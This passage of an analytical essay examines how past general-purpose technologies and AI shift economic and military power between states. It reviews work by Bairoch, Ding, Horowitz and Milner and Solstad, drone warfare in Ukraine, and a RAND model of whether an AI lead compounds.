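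|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32.8% | 33.3% | 29.8% | 19.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| India (including present-day Pakistan) | 24.5% | 19.7% | 17.6% | 8.6% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 19.9% | 22.9% | 18.5% |
| United States | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 23.6% |
| Germany | 2.9% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.9% | 8.5% | 13.2% |

On these figures, China and India together made 57% of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and 8% in 1900. Most of China's loss of share came from growth elsewhere. Bairoch's estimates imply that world output rose more than fourfold over the period, while China's own output fell by about a fifth. If China had kept its output at its 1750 level, its share in 1900 would still have been only about 8%. A state can therefore lose most of its relative position while producing nearly as much as before. India lost an even larger proportion of its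 share because its output fell by about 70%.

Historians dispute these figures. Nobody counted Chinese or Indian manufacturing in 1750, so Bairoch estimated it from population and assumptions about what each person made and used. He put output per head in China and India at 70% to 80% of the British level in 1750. Angus Maddison, who produced the best-known rival estimates of historical incomes, thought Bairoch had placed Asia too close to Europe at the start. If Bairoch's 1750 figures for China and India were double the true values, the two countries' combined share would have been about 40%. A fall from 40% to 8% is still far larger than any change in Ding's three cases, so the direction of the shift is much more certain than its size.

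The role of technology is also in dispute. British machine-spun yarn undercut Indian spinners, but India was under British rule for most of this period and could not set its own tariffs. *Deindustrialization in 18th and 19th Century India* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2008) argues that the decline began before British factories could have caused it. The Mughal empire broke up and droughts became more frequent, which raised grain prices and weavers' wages and made Indian cloth less competitive abroad. China suffered foreign invasions and a civil war that killed tens of millions. Steamships and better guns helped Britain win its wars in China, so technology caused some of the political damage too, but nobody has separated these effects precisely.

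Bairoch estimated that by 1913 Germany's share of world manufacturing had reached 14.8%, while Britain's had fallen to 13.6%. Germany therefore overtook Britain in total manufacturing but not in productivity, partly because it had many more people. The summary of Ding's thesis describes both America and Germany as overtaking Britain, but his later work treats only the American rise as a change of leadership. A leading-sector theorist could fairly reply that Germany's factories had given it a great deal of power, whatever its output per worker. Because wars draw on total output, a neighbour planning its defences would have had more reason to watch Germany's share of manufacturing than its productivity.

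### What three cases can establish

Ding chose two of his three cases because economic leadership changed. This is a sensible way to study how technology contributes to such a change, but it cannot show how often new technologies cause one. The third case, Japan, helps because leadership did not change there, but one such case leaves many possible explanations open.

In a podcast by the European think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said his book did not fully explain Britain's rise. The book examines how technology would have enabled Britain to lead if technology was the driving force. Someone who thinks coal deposits, naval victories or colonial trade mattered more could accept everything Ding says about mechanics and still think technology played only a minor part.

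The two theories are also hard to test separately because their lists of technologies overlap. In Ding's study of Britain, the candidate leading sectors are cotton textiles, iron and steam power, and the candidate general-purpose technologies are iron, the steam engine and the factory system. Britain's strength in iron or steam is therefore evidence for both theories until we know how it helped. Ding asks whether the benefit came from the iron industry's own profits or from the use of iron in other industries. This test is reasonable, but it requires judgement about which effects to count.

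Leading-sector theorists disagree about which industries led, and economists have not agreed on a list of general-purpose technologies. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted 24 in *Economic Transformations* (2005), beginning with the domestication of plants. With so many to choose from, a historian who already knows which country led can usually find a technology that spread widely there.

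The journal *Asia Policy* published essays on the book by several invited scholars, along with Ding's reply, as *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner, who teaches international politics at Tufts University, found the historical argument persuasive but doubted its use for prediction, because if nobody can recognise a general-purpose technology until it has transformed the economy, the theory explains only the past. He also pointed out that if diffusion takes decades, the causes of a change in leadership are in place long before any government has a political reason to act on them.

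Ding accepted that general-purpose technologies are difficult to identify early but thought progress was possible. Researchers can count how many different kinds of patent mention a technology, or how many industries advertise for people who understand it. He told The Wire China that AI scores higher on such measures than biotechnology or blockchain. These methods can show that a technology has many potential uses, but not how much it will add to productivity in any of them.

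Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, raised a more basic objection, that Ding does not specify in advance which institutions make good skill infrastructure. Without that, an analyst could call a country's training system effective because the technology spread, then use the training system to explain the spread, which is circular. Ding replied that the institutions change over time, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but that their function stays the same. This makes the theory more flexible but also harder to refute. His cross-country test helps avoid the circularity because it has to measure skills separately from the spread of computers.

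The reviewers also asked why governments differ so much in what they build. Drezner complained that the book contains no politics, although every new technology creates losers who may try to stop it. Ding suggested one political obstacle, which is that the benefits of diffusion are spread thinly over many firms, while support for a leading industry gives a small group of winners a strong reason to lobby. He thought decentralised systems might respond better to changing demands for skills, but left the question to others.

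David Kang, of the University of Southern California, explained the Japanese case more simply. He argued that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States, and that its governments then failed to make economic reforms. Kang compared an American population of 350 million in the 1990s with Japan's 130 million, which overstates the difference, since the United States had about 250 million people in 1990. But even with about half as many people, Japan would have needed about twice the American income per head to match the American economy.

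Ding answered that the challenge was real. In the first half of the 1990s, he wrote, Japan's income per head reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. These figures cannot use the same prices, because Japan had about half the American population, and 85% of the income per head would then give it about 43% of the output. The 71% figure presumably converts yen at the market exchange rate, when the yen was exceptionally strong, while the 85% figure adjusts for what money could buy in each country. On the adjusted measure, Japan was close to the United States in productivity but far behind in total output. The case is therefore a good test of which economy would lead in productivity, which is what Ding set out to explain, but a much weaker test of which state would be more powerful.

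Ding has made a forecast about AI, which avoids the problem of choosing cases after the result is known. He expected the United States to spread AI through its economy more successfully than China, partly because many more American universities could train people in it. By his count, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese ones had at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference. He also found that China ranked around the world's top ten on indicators of innovation but closer to fortieth on indicators of diffusion. China's rank may have improved since then, and these indicators capture only some of what makes firms adopt a technology. But later events can prove his forecast wrong, which is not possible for an explanation of Britain's rise.

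### Competition as a cause of adoption

Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, argued that technology affects relative power but world politics also affects how fast technology changes. If so, a rising power's quick adoption of a technology doesn't by itself show that the technology caused the rise, because rivalry with other powers may have prompted the adoption.

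The most extensive evidence comes from Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* (2021). They observe that most countries get nearly all their technology from abroad, and that established interests at home often resist it. For example, a canal company that expects to lose business to railways may persuade the government to block railway construction. Milner and Solstad argue that governments overrule such opposition more often when they fear other states.

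In their formal model, the fear depends on how evenly power is spread. A government decides how far to support a new technology that consumers want and existing firms oppose. With probability p, it then enters a dispute with another state whose strength could lie anywhere between −γ and γ. The ratio p/γ measures how competitive the international system is. When γ is small, potential opponents are close in strength, so a small improvement is more likely to decide a dispute.

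As a simplified example, suppose the stronger side always wins and the government can add one unit to its strength. The chance that this unit changes the outcome is 1/(2γ), which is 5% if γ is 10 and 1% if γ is 50. The government therefore has more reason to offend the canal company when γ is 10. Firms and consumers also want to avoid losing a dispute, so opposition to the technology weakens at the same time.

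To test the idea, Milner and Solstad followed 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured how quickly the number of units per person grew each year and stopped counting a technology once it was becoming obsolete. For the distribution of power, they used a standard index of concentration:

√[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)],

where πᵢ is state i's share of the world's capabilities and n is the number of states. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has everything. For two states with 60 and 40 units of power, it is 0.2, and for states with 90 and 10, it is 0.8.

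Technologies spread faster when power was less concentrated. When the index was one standard deviation below its mean, at 0.24 rather than 0.28, the average technology spread at 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Over twenty years, use per person would grow about threefold at the higher rate and 2.3-fold at the lower one. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. Economists call this Granger causality. It shows which change came first, but a third factor that affected concentration first and adoption later would produce the same pattern.

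Democracy may be one such factor. In the worldwide data, the estimated effect of concentration shrank by about a third when Milner and Solstad controlled for how democratic the average country was, though it remained substantial. Another worry is that their measure of capabilities includes steel production and energy use, which depend on technology, but the result held when they left both out. When they dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat, the effect became about 20% stronger, as one would expect if fear of rivals was driving adoption.

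Sweden shows how the process might work. For more than 25 years, its parliament debated and rejected proposals to pay for railways, and attempts to build them with private money failed. After the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, Swedish politicians began to worry about the country's security. Supporters of public funding presented railways as a matter of defence, and one future finance minister compared them to fortifications. The state agreed to build the main lines, and by the early 1870s it was spending almost 15% of its revenue on railways.

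The speeches are good evidence that fear of war changed the government's mind, but weaker evidence that the worldwide distribution of power mattered, because the concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853. By Milner and Solstad's estimate, a change of that size would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The war itself probably mattered more, although it was over a thousand miles away and politicians in Stockholm worried at first about its indirect consequences, not about an attack on Sweden.

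Milner and Solstad explain why many countries adopt technology quickly in some periods. They say explicitly that they do not explain why some countries adopt it faster than others, so their result is compatible with Ding's. If every state faces the same pressure and responds equally well, they all adopt faster and their shares of power stay the same. Shares change if some states can respond more because they have more engineers or governments better able to overcome opposition. Rivalry could explain why adoption was rapid in the late nineteenth century, and skill infrastructure could explain why the United States gained more from it than Britain did.

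### Who gains, and whether anyone does

Leading-sector theory and diffusion theory differ on who gains from a new technology and when, but both imply that states' relative positions change. A technology would leave shares of economic power unchanged only if states gained from it in equal proportion, both in the early years of monopoly and in the decades when it spreads. None of the three industrial revolutions came close to this, and differences in access to technology still account for part of the income gap between rich and poor countries.

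This record supports the default reading of "inherently" for economic power, with some allowance for how Ding selected his cases. It gives less support to the claim that a general-purpose technology must shift relative power, because nobody in these periods tried and failed to keep shares fixed. It also does not imply that the leader will change. By Kang's figures, Japan's economy grew by about a third between 1990 and 2019, while the American economy roughly doubled. The United States led in both years, but Japan's output relative to America's fell by about a third, and computers were only one of the reasons.

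## Which armed forces gained from earlier technologies, and which gain from AI?

A country's economy can adopt a technology quickly while its armed forces adopt it slowly. A firm that falls behind may lose customers within a few years, but a navy may not discover that it has fallen behind until the next war. Evidence about which economies gained from earlier technologies is therefore not enough to show which armed forces gained, although a richer state can afford a larger force.

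### Cost and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far an armed force must reorganise itself to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. He defines an innovation as a major change in how forces fight, so new equipment alone does not count. An army that gives each platoon a drone has innovated only if it also changes how it fights, for example by retraining its gunners, promoting its drone pilots and planning attacks around what the drones can see.

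An expensive innovation tends to reinforce the existing ranking of states because few can afford to copy it, while a cheap one threatens the states at the top. When an innovation requires a lot of reorganisation, the first state to manage it keeps its advantage for longer, because rivals cannot buy a different promotion system the way they can buy ships. The leading power may fail to reorganise, since it has the most invested in the old way of fighting.

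Horowitz tested the theory on four cases. *Book Review*, an assessment of his book in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, reports how he classified them.

| Innovation | Cost | Reorganisation | Who adopted it or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | The United States; most other navies tried to counter carriers with submarines and missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | The major powers, relative to other states |
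| Battleships | Medium | Medium | Newer naval powers such as Germany, after an initial setback |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it; older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

Horowitz judges whether a force can reorganise by how narrowly it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without a lost war or a change of regime. The reviewer finds these indicators vague and warns that an analyst could reason in a circle, inferring that a navy was able to change from the fact that it did. That is a real risk, but budgets and planning documents exist before anyone knows whether a force will succeed in adopting a technology, so the indicators can in principle support a prediction.

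The reviewer's complaint that the theory leaves out the workforce's level of education, which is close to what Ding considers decisive for whole economies, is harder to answer. The theory also barely accounts for how badly a state wants an innovation. North Korea, for example, has nuclear weapons despite being one of the world's poorest countries. The theory doesn't cover quantity either. The Swiss Guard and the Chinese army both have rifles, but in very different numbers.

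### Aircraft carriers and HMS Dreadnought

Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier with HMS *Furious* in 1918. According to Horowitz in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, the Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships and saw the carrier as a way to improve at this by sending up aircraft to spot targets for the guns. The American and Japanese navies came to treat the carrier as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. This also required learning to launch and recover aircraft from a moving deck and coordinate them with other ships, which the Soviet Union tried for decades to master without success.

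Britain's lag in adopting aircraft carriers is usually blamed on its battleship admirals, and geography also mattered. The United States and Japan faced each other across the Pacific, where a mobile airfield was more useful than in the North Sea. Part of the difference in adoption may therefore reflect what each navy needed, and the theory is weakest on that point.

Land forces provide similar cases. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) notes that all the European powers had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move an army quickly. In 1940 France and Britain had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but lost to German forces that used them together in a new way.

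HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, changed the balance in a different way, by lowering the value of existing ships. It carried ten 12-inch guns and could reach 21 knots, while earlier battleships carried a few heavy guns and many lighter ones and reached 18 or 19 knots at best. It made most of Britain's own battle fleet out of date, along with everyone else's. *The Dreadnought Race*, a book chapter on the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany, puts the extra cost at only £181,000 a ship, in a naval budget of £31 million.

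A simplified example shows why this hurt the leader. Suppose one navy has 40 old battleships and its rival has 20, so the leader has 67% of the total. Each side then builds five ships of a new type, and an old ship now counts for a quarter of a new one. The leader has the equivalent of 15 new ships and the rival has 10, so the leader's share falls to 60%. If old ships count for nothing, the two sides are equal at five each. The leader can restore its share only by building new ships faster than the rival.

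Germany was behind at first but then gained on Britain, according to Horowitz, because it had less of an old fleet to replace. By 1908 it had almost caught up. *Dreadnought* was not the only cause, because the British government was also holding down naval spending to repay debt and pay for pensions. The ship narrowed Britain's lead but did not end it, and Britain still had more dreadnoughts than Germany when war began in 1914.

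Britain could hardly have protected its old fleet by not building *Dreadnought*. Japan laid down an all-big-gun battleship five months earlier, although it ran short of guns and finished the ship with a mixed armament, and American designers had begun work on their own version in 1904. If rivals were about to make the old ships obsolete anyway, Britain would have lost part of its lead either way and could choose only whether to build first.

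### Electricity and submarines

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how general-purpose technologies, as opposed to single kinds of weapon such as the battleship or the carrier, affect armed forces. They expected such a technology to have many different military uses, to add to military strength indirectly by making industry more productive, and to take decades to have its full effect. They call a change with these three features a general-purpose military transformation, and they used electricity to test the idea.

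Electricity's uses were broad and hard to foresee. It gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and electrically fired guns, whereas writers in the 1880s and 1890s had imagined guns that fired electric shocks and rays that destroyed armies. Electrical range-finding and communications also helped officers direct all the heavy guns of a dreadnought, the most famous weapon of the period, from one place.

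Electricity helped armed forces indirectly, because electric motors in factories made mass production easier. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electricity was only one reason for this, since the United States also had more workers and was out of reach of German bombers.

The US Navy could have begun to adopt radio in 1899 but did not fully integrate it for another 15 years, because senior officers thought that radioed orders would undermine their authority on board. Even the first countries to adopt the main electrical innovations did not use them widely until just before the First World War.

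Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces depend on civilian industry for a general-purpose technology such as electricity, because most of its uses, and therefore most of its engineers, are civilian. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army also preferred direct current for its coastal forts until the cost of running separate power systems pushed it towards the alternating current that commercial utilities used. A general-purpose technology should therefore favour forces backed by strong civilian industry.

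To test this, Ding and Dafoe compared Britain and Russia in electrification and in submarines. Both technologies disrupted warfare in the same period, but submarines had few civilian uses. If Russia had lagged equally in both, poverty or conservative officers might explain it. If it lagged mainly in electrification, the likely cause is something that electrification needs and submarines do not.

Russia lagged much further behind in electrification. It had some early successes, including electric mines that damaged two British ships in the Crimean War and the first use of radio jamming in combat, in 1904. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. But the country had no leading electrical company and imported parts such as high-voltage transformers, which its own factories could not replace when the First World War cut off supplies. Ding and Dafoe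 calculate that Russia took until 1930 to generate as much electricity per head as Britain had in 1910.

Poor communications contributed to Russia's defeat at Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany captured 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a few manual Morse machines. Russian units also lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so German commanders could read their marching orders.

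Russian submarines did much better. Russia entered the First World War with 18 diesel-electric boats, and its best classes matched foreign designs. In the Baltic, Russia's *Bars* class sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 in total. Russia had also launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. Ding and Dafoe attribute the contrast to the number of people each technology required. A submarine fleet needed a small group of specialists, while electrification needed engineers and technicians throughout the armed forces and the industries that supplied them.

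The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the technology. The submarine evidence concerns Russia's navy and the most dramatic electrical failure concerns its army, so differences between the two services may explain part of the gap. Counts of sinkings also depend on how many boats each country sent and how many targets they met. And general economic backwardness could harm a technology that needs thousands of skilled people more than one that needs a few hundred. In that case Russia lacked engineers of every kind, and a better electrical industry alone would not have solved the problem. These explanations are difficult to separate with only one pair of countries to compare.

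### Does commercial technology level the field?

Drezner expected general-purpose technologies to have a greater levelling effect than "prestige" technologies such as space programmes, which have high fixed costs and need more government involvement. Horowitz's similar argument about AI depends on whether armed forces can use algorithms much like those that civilian firms develop. If they can, the technology should spread quickly and gaps between militaries should narrow. If the important military uses have no civilian equivalent, the first state to develop them could keep its advantage for longer, and competition would be mainly among forces that are already strong. Horowitz also acknowledged that computing power might be too expensive for all but the wealthiest states.

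Ding and Dafoe dispute the inference that a technology that spreads quickly will narrow the gaps between armed forces. A force that buys one electric generator has acquired the technology, but it has not electrified. If the strongest armed forces also have the strongest civilian industry behind them, they will make more use of what everyone can buy, and their lead will hold or grow.

The two positions are closer than they look, because both separate having a technology from using it well. Suppose that full use of AI would raise a force's power by half, and let *a* be the fraction of that gain a force actually achieves. Its power is then

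P × (1 + 0.5a),

where P is its power before AI. States A and B start with 60 and 40 units, and both can buy the same systems. The outcome depends on how well each of them uses what it buys:

| | A's *a* | B's *a* | A's power | B's power | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use it equally well | 0.8 | 0.8 | 84 | 56 | 60% |
| A has the stronger industrial base | 0.8 | 0.4 | 84 | 48 | 64% |
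| A resists reorganisation | 0.2 | 0.8 | 66 | 56 | 54% |

Fast diffusion can take away a leader's head start, but it raises the follower's share only if the follower also makes better use of the technology. Ding and Dafoe expect the outcome in the second row when the leader also has the stronger industry, while Horowitz sees the third as the danger for the United States. The theories differ on whether a lack of engineers or an unwillingness to change is the greater obstacle, and a force can face both.

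Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that imitating them no longer saves a rising state much time or money. They are disputing what they call the "advantage of backwardness", the assumption among many theorists of international relations that a rising state saves both by learning from the leader's research. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to *Dreadnought*, but a century later China struggled to match American stealth fighters, although it had access to global supply chains and could try to steal designs through computer networks. An F-35 contains more than 300,000 parts, and stolen drawings do not provide the experience needed to make them work together.

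In 2018, Horowitz described stealth as an outlier, harder to copy than almost any other military technology of the past few centuries. If he is right, comparing battleships with stealth fighters overstates how much harder imitation has become in general. The argument that imitation has become harder also applies unevenly to AI. A trained model is a file, so anyone who steals a copy has the whole model. A system that must coordinate aircraft, ships and satellites despite enemy jamming and deception looks much more like the stealth fighter. AI software could therefore spread quickly, while complex weapons that depend on it spread slowly.

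### Which uses of AI disrupt a military

Adoption-capacity theory implies that the leading forces should find some uses of AI easy to adopt and others very hard. Project Maven, an American programme that began by using image recognition to search drone footage, helps analysts do a job they already had. It threatens nobody's career, and a force with more drones has more footage to search, so this kind of AI should favour those already ahead. Large swarms of cheap drones should be much harder for the US Air Force to adopt, because they would challenge its reliance on small fleets of expensive aircraft, on which it has built its organisation and the status of its pilots.

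Horowitz saw a warning sign in the US Navy's decision to buy the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed aircraft, instead of an armed drone based on the X-47B. The X-47B was an experimental aircraft that could take off from carriers and land on them autonomously. The decision closely resembles Britain's use of carriers, since both navies used a new machine to support an old one. But one procurement decision is weak evidence, and the US Navy may have had good reasons to want more range for the aircraft it already owned.

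Smaller rich countries may have the most to gain relative to their size. Australia, Singapore and Israel have money and technical skill but few potential recruits, so machines that replace soldiers relieve their main shortage.

Ding and Dafoe advise against expecting any of this soon. They date the current wave of AI from breakthroughs in the early 2010s and calculate that, if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, its full military effect might not arrive until around the 2050s. That estimate rests on a single precedent, and electrification required generators, wires and new machines, whereas much AI software can run on equipment that forces already have. This should shorten part of the delay, but training, doctrine and procurement will still take time even if the software improves.

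### AI in war since 2024

The war in Ukraine is the main test so far of AI in fighting between two large armies. Radio jamming cuts the link between many small attack drones and their pilots in the last moments before impact. Ukrainian firms responded by adding image-recognition software to the drones. The pilot chooses a target, and the software steers the drone towards it after the signal fails. Ukrainian officials and developers have claimed hit rates of around 80% with this guidance, against well under half without it. These figures come from people who make or buy the drones. Weather, the pilot's skill and the choice of target also affect hit rates, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement is due to the software.

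Russia adapted by putting image recognition on some of its own drones, including models in which Ukrainian intelligence said it had found commercially available AI processors. It also flew drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, and Ukraine soon did the same. The cable solves much the same problem as the AI, although it limits how far and how freely the drone can fly. An advantage from AI can therefore disappear when a rival copies it or finds a cheaper substitute.

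In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack Russian bombers at several airfields. The service said that AI had helped guide drones that lost their signal, and it claimed to have hit about twice as many aircraft as American officials estimated. Even by the American estimate, cheap drones destroyed or damaged bombers that Russia could not easily replace. But the attack depended above all on getting the drones close to the airfields undetected, and nobody has shown how many fewer aircraft they would have hit without AI.

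Elsewhere, AI has mostly helped strong forces find targets faster. An official at US Central Command said in February 2024 that machine-learning software had helped identify targets for air strikes in the Middle East. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that year that their army had used AI to mark very large numbers of people in Gaza as suspected militants, often with little human checking. The army disputed this account and said that analysts verified targets independently. *Artificial Intelligence and Modern Warfare* (2025), a preprint, lists excessive trust in a machine's recommendations among the main risks of military AI. A longer list of targets is weak evidence of military effectiveness if many of the people on it are not combatants.

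The use of small drones in Ukraine fits Horowitz's commercial scenario fairly well. Both sides could obtain the components, each copied the other quickly, and the weaker side gained a cheap way to destroy expensive equipment. Ding and Dafoe's argument matters more as the numbers grow, because an army that loses thousands of drones a month needs an industry that can replace them. Ukraine and Russia both rely partly on industry in China for many of their motors, batteries and cameras, and China could restrict supplies to either side.

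## Does a lead in AI grow or shrink over time?

Ukraine and Russia copied each other's drones so quickly that neither kept an advantage from AI for long. A country's overall lead in AI might disappear the same way, or it might grow, because AI can help researchers build better AI and bring in income to pay for more chips. A rival has little reason to change its plans over a lead that lasts a few months, but a lead that keeps growing could eventually decide most disputes between the two countries.

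### Erosion and compounding

Followers can catch up with a leader in AI by reading its published research, buying chips and services from abroad, or stealing a trained model. According to Stanford HAI figures cited in Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Abiri, a legal scholar, uses these figures to argue against dropping safety rules in order to win an AI race. If a lead lasts only months, a government that gives up safety for speed gains little. Earlier leads, such as Britain's in machinery, also shrank as other countries learned to copy the technology.

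The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a leader in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority for complete world domination. The best-known route is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, and progress keeps accelerating. A country that entered this process six months before its rivals would get further ahead every month.

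In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued that a lead could become decisive through gradual progress, without such a sudden change. In 2025, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate growth, stressed that faster growth could make a state dominant through economic size alone. For example, if state A starts with 60 units of output and grows by 10% a year, while state B starts with 40 and grows by 5%, A's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 79% after twenty years.

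Imitation and compounding can operate at the same time, so whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on which is stronger. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) compares the two in a single model.

### The RAND model

Tobias Sytsma's model follows three gaps between a leader and a follower. The technology gap compares how good their AI is, the deployment gap compares how much work AI does in their economies, and the hardware gap compares the chips, data centres and energy they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's level and the follower's, so zero means they are equal and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

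The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once that ends, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations describe what happens:

yearly change in x = λx·x + β·z

yearly change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

Here x is the technology gap and z is the deployment gap. λx and λz are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks on its own. If λx is −0.2, for example, imitation closes the technology gap at a rate of 20% a year. β is how much the leader's AI improves when people use it more, perhaps because developers see where it fails. ρ is how much use increases when the AI improves.

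Suppose both λs are negative, so that each gap would close if the other did not exist. The technology gap grows only if the gain from use, βz, exceeds what imitation removes, which requires z/x to be above −λx/β. The deployment gap grows only if z/x is below ρ/(−λz). Both can grow together only if some value of z/x meets both requirements, and such a value exists when

βρ > λxλz.

A lead can therefore keep growing although followers copy it all the time.

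In a case Sytsma calls the development flywheel, both λs are −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows. If the two gaps are equal, each shrinks at 20% a year through imitation and grows at 90% a year because of the other, so it roughly doubles every year. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. If the leader's income starts at 1.1 times the follower's, it reaches about 1.2 times after one year, 1.5 times after two and more than 400 times after six.

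In the "scaling wall" case, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the lead fades, eventually halving about every four years.

In an intelligence explosion, λx is positive because better AI widens the technology gap faster than imitation closes it. Sytsma always makes λz negative, so λxλz is also negative and the condition for growth holds automatically.

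The flywheel is extremely fast partly because the equations keep the feedback equally strong however far ahead the leader gets. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster the further they fell behind, a growing lead could level off at a very large size.

### When hardware runs short

A leader cannot deploy AI that it has no chips or electricity to run. When hardware limits deployment, the feedback has to pass through money: extra income buys hardware, the hardware runs more AI, and wider use improves the technology. Let μ be how strongly an income gap adds to the hardware gap, and λh the hardware gap's own tendency to shrink. If investment responds quickly to income, a lead grows when

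βμ > λx(λh + μ).

In the flywheel case with λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still grows, but the logarithmic gap now doubles about every four and a half years instead of every year. If μ is only 0.01, the left side falls to 0.009 and the right side rises to 0.038, so the lead shrinks. With the other values unchanged, the lead grows only if μ exceeds about 0.036.

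Sytsma chose the range for μ to correspond to a country spending between 0.3% and 10% of its output on AI infrastructure each year, with 10% being a wartime level of effort. The threshold in this example is about 3.6% of output. Caixin Global (2026) puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, roughly 1% of American output. That figure probably leaves out much of what the largest technology companies spend on their own data centres, so the true share could be well above 1%. Even so, unless AI also learned very quickly from use or improved itself, the United States would have to spend a great deal on hardware to make its lead grow.

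Slow investment delays a large income gap but does not prevent one. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows under the same condition whether investment is fast or slow.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted between three months and two years, and investment was either fast or slow. Depending on the combination, the lead faded in 20% to 24% of runs, while the income gap reached a hundredfold within twenty years in 39% to 62%.

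| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many runs converged, because it widens the initial gap without changing the feedback. In the remaining runs the lead was growing, but often very slowly. After twenty years, the leader's income in those runs was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the lead was growing, although few governments would call a 30% lead decisive.

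A hundredfold gap is extreme, since a leader starting from equality would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for twenty years to reach it. Of the 2,024 runs that did, 96% had a positive λx, meaning their AI progress reinforced itself. Another 80 reached it mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually runs into a shortage of hardware. Sytsma's blog post *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which shares the report's title, gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI and 14.5 years without it.

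Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. In the "full-stack denial" policy, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the growth of the leader's infrastructure. The strongest version of this policy prevented the hundredfold gap in 11.5% of runs with self-reinforcing AI and 92.8% of runs without it. A milder policy, which used technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented the gap in 0.8% and 19.3% of runs, respectively.

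The contrast between 11.5% and 92.8% depends on how much the policy can slow the leader's research. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. If λx starts at 0.3, it falls to 0.24, and the lead keeps growing. In a case without self-reinforcement, the policy only has to weaken a loop that barely sustains itself. A policy that cut research more deeply would do better, so the results don't show that denial must fail against an intelligence explosion. Strong denial also worked better when the follower began while the gap was still small, averting about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases.

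Denial also requires the follower to control something the leader needs. American export controls on chips slow a follower, not the leader.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

The simulation draws λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of runs assume self-reinforcing AI (λx > 0). In those runs, the lead cannot fade, whatever the other parameters are. At most about 37.5% of runs could have converged, and more than half of those did. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the simulation that a country with a lead in AI has about a 50% chance of becoming a hundred times richer than its rival.

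With a range from −0.30 to 0.10, only 25% of draws would have had self-reinforcement (positive λx). Separating the runs with self-reinforcement from those without it partly corrects for the choice of range. About 78% of the runs with positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, against about 5.5% of the others. Someone who gives self-reinforcing AI a 10% chance would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at 0.1 × 78% + 0.9 × 5.5%, or about 13%, instead of the 51% across all runs.

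Sytsma took the upper limit for λx from research on automating AI development. Software improvements have recently doubled AI's effective computing power about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumes that automation would make this growth four times as fast, adding three times the current rate. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the general quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader. The result is 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53, which he rounds down. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the figure would be 0.21.

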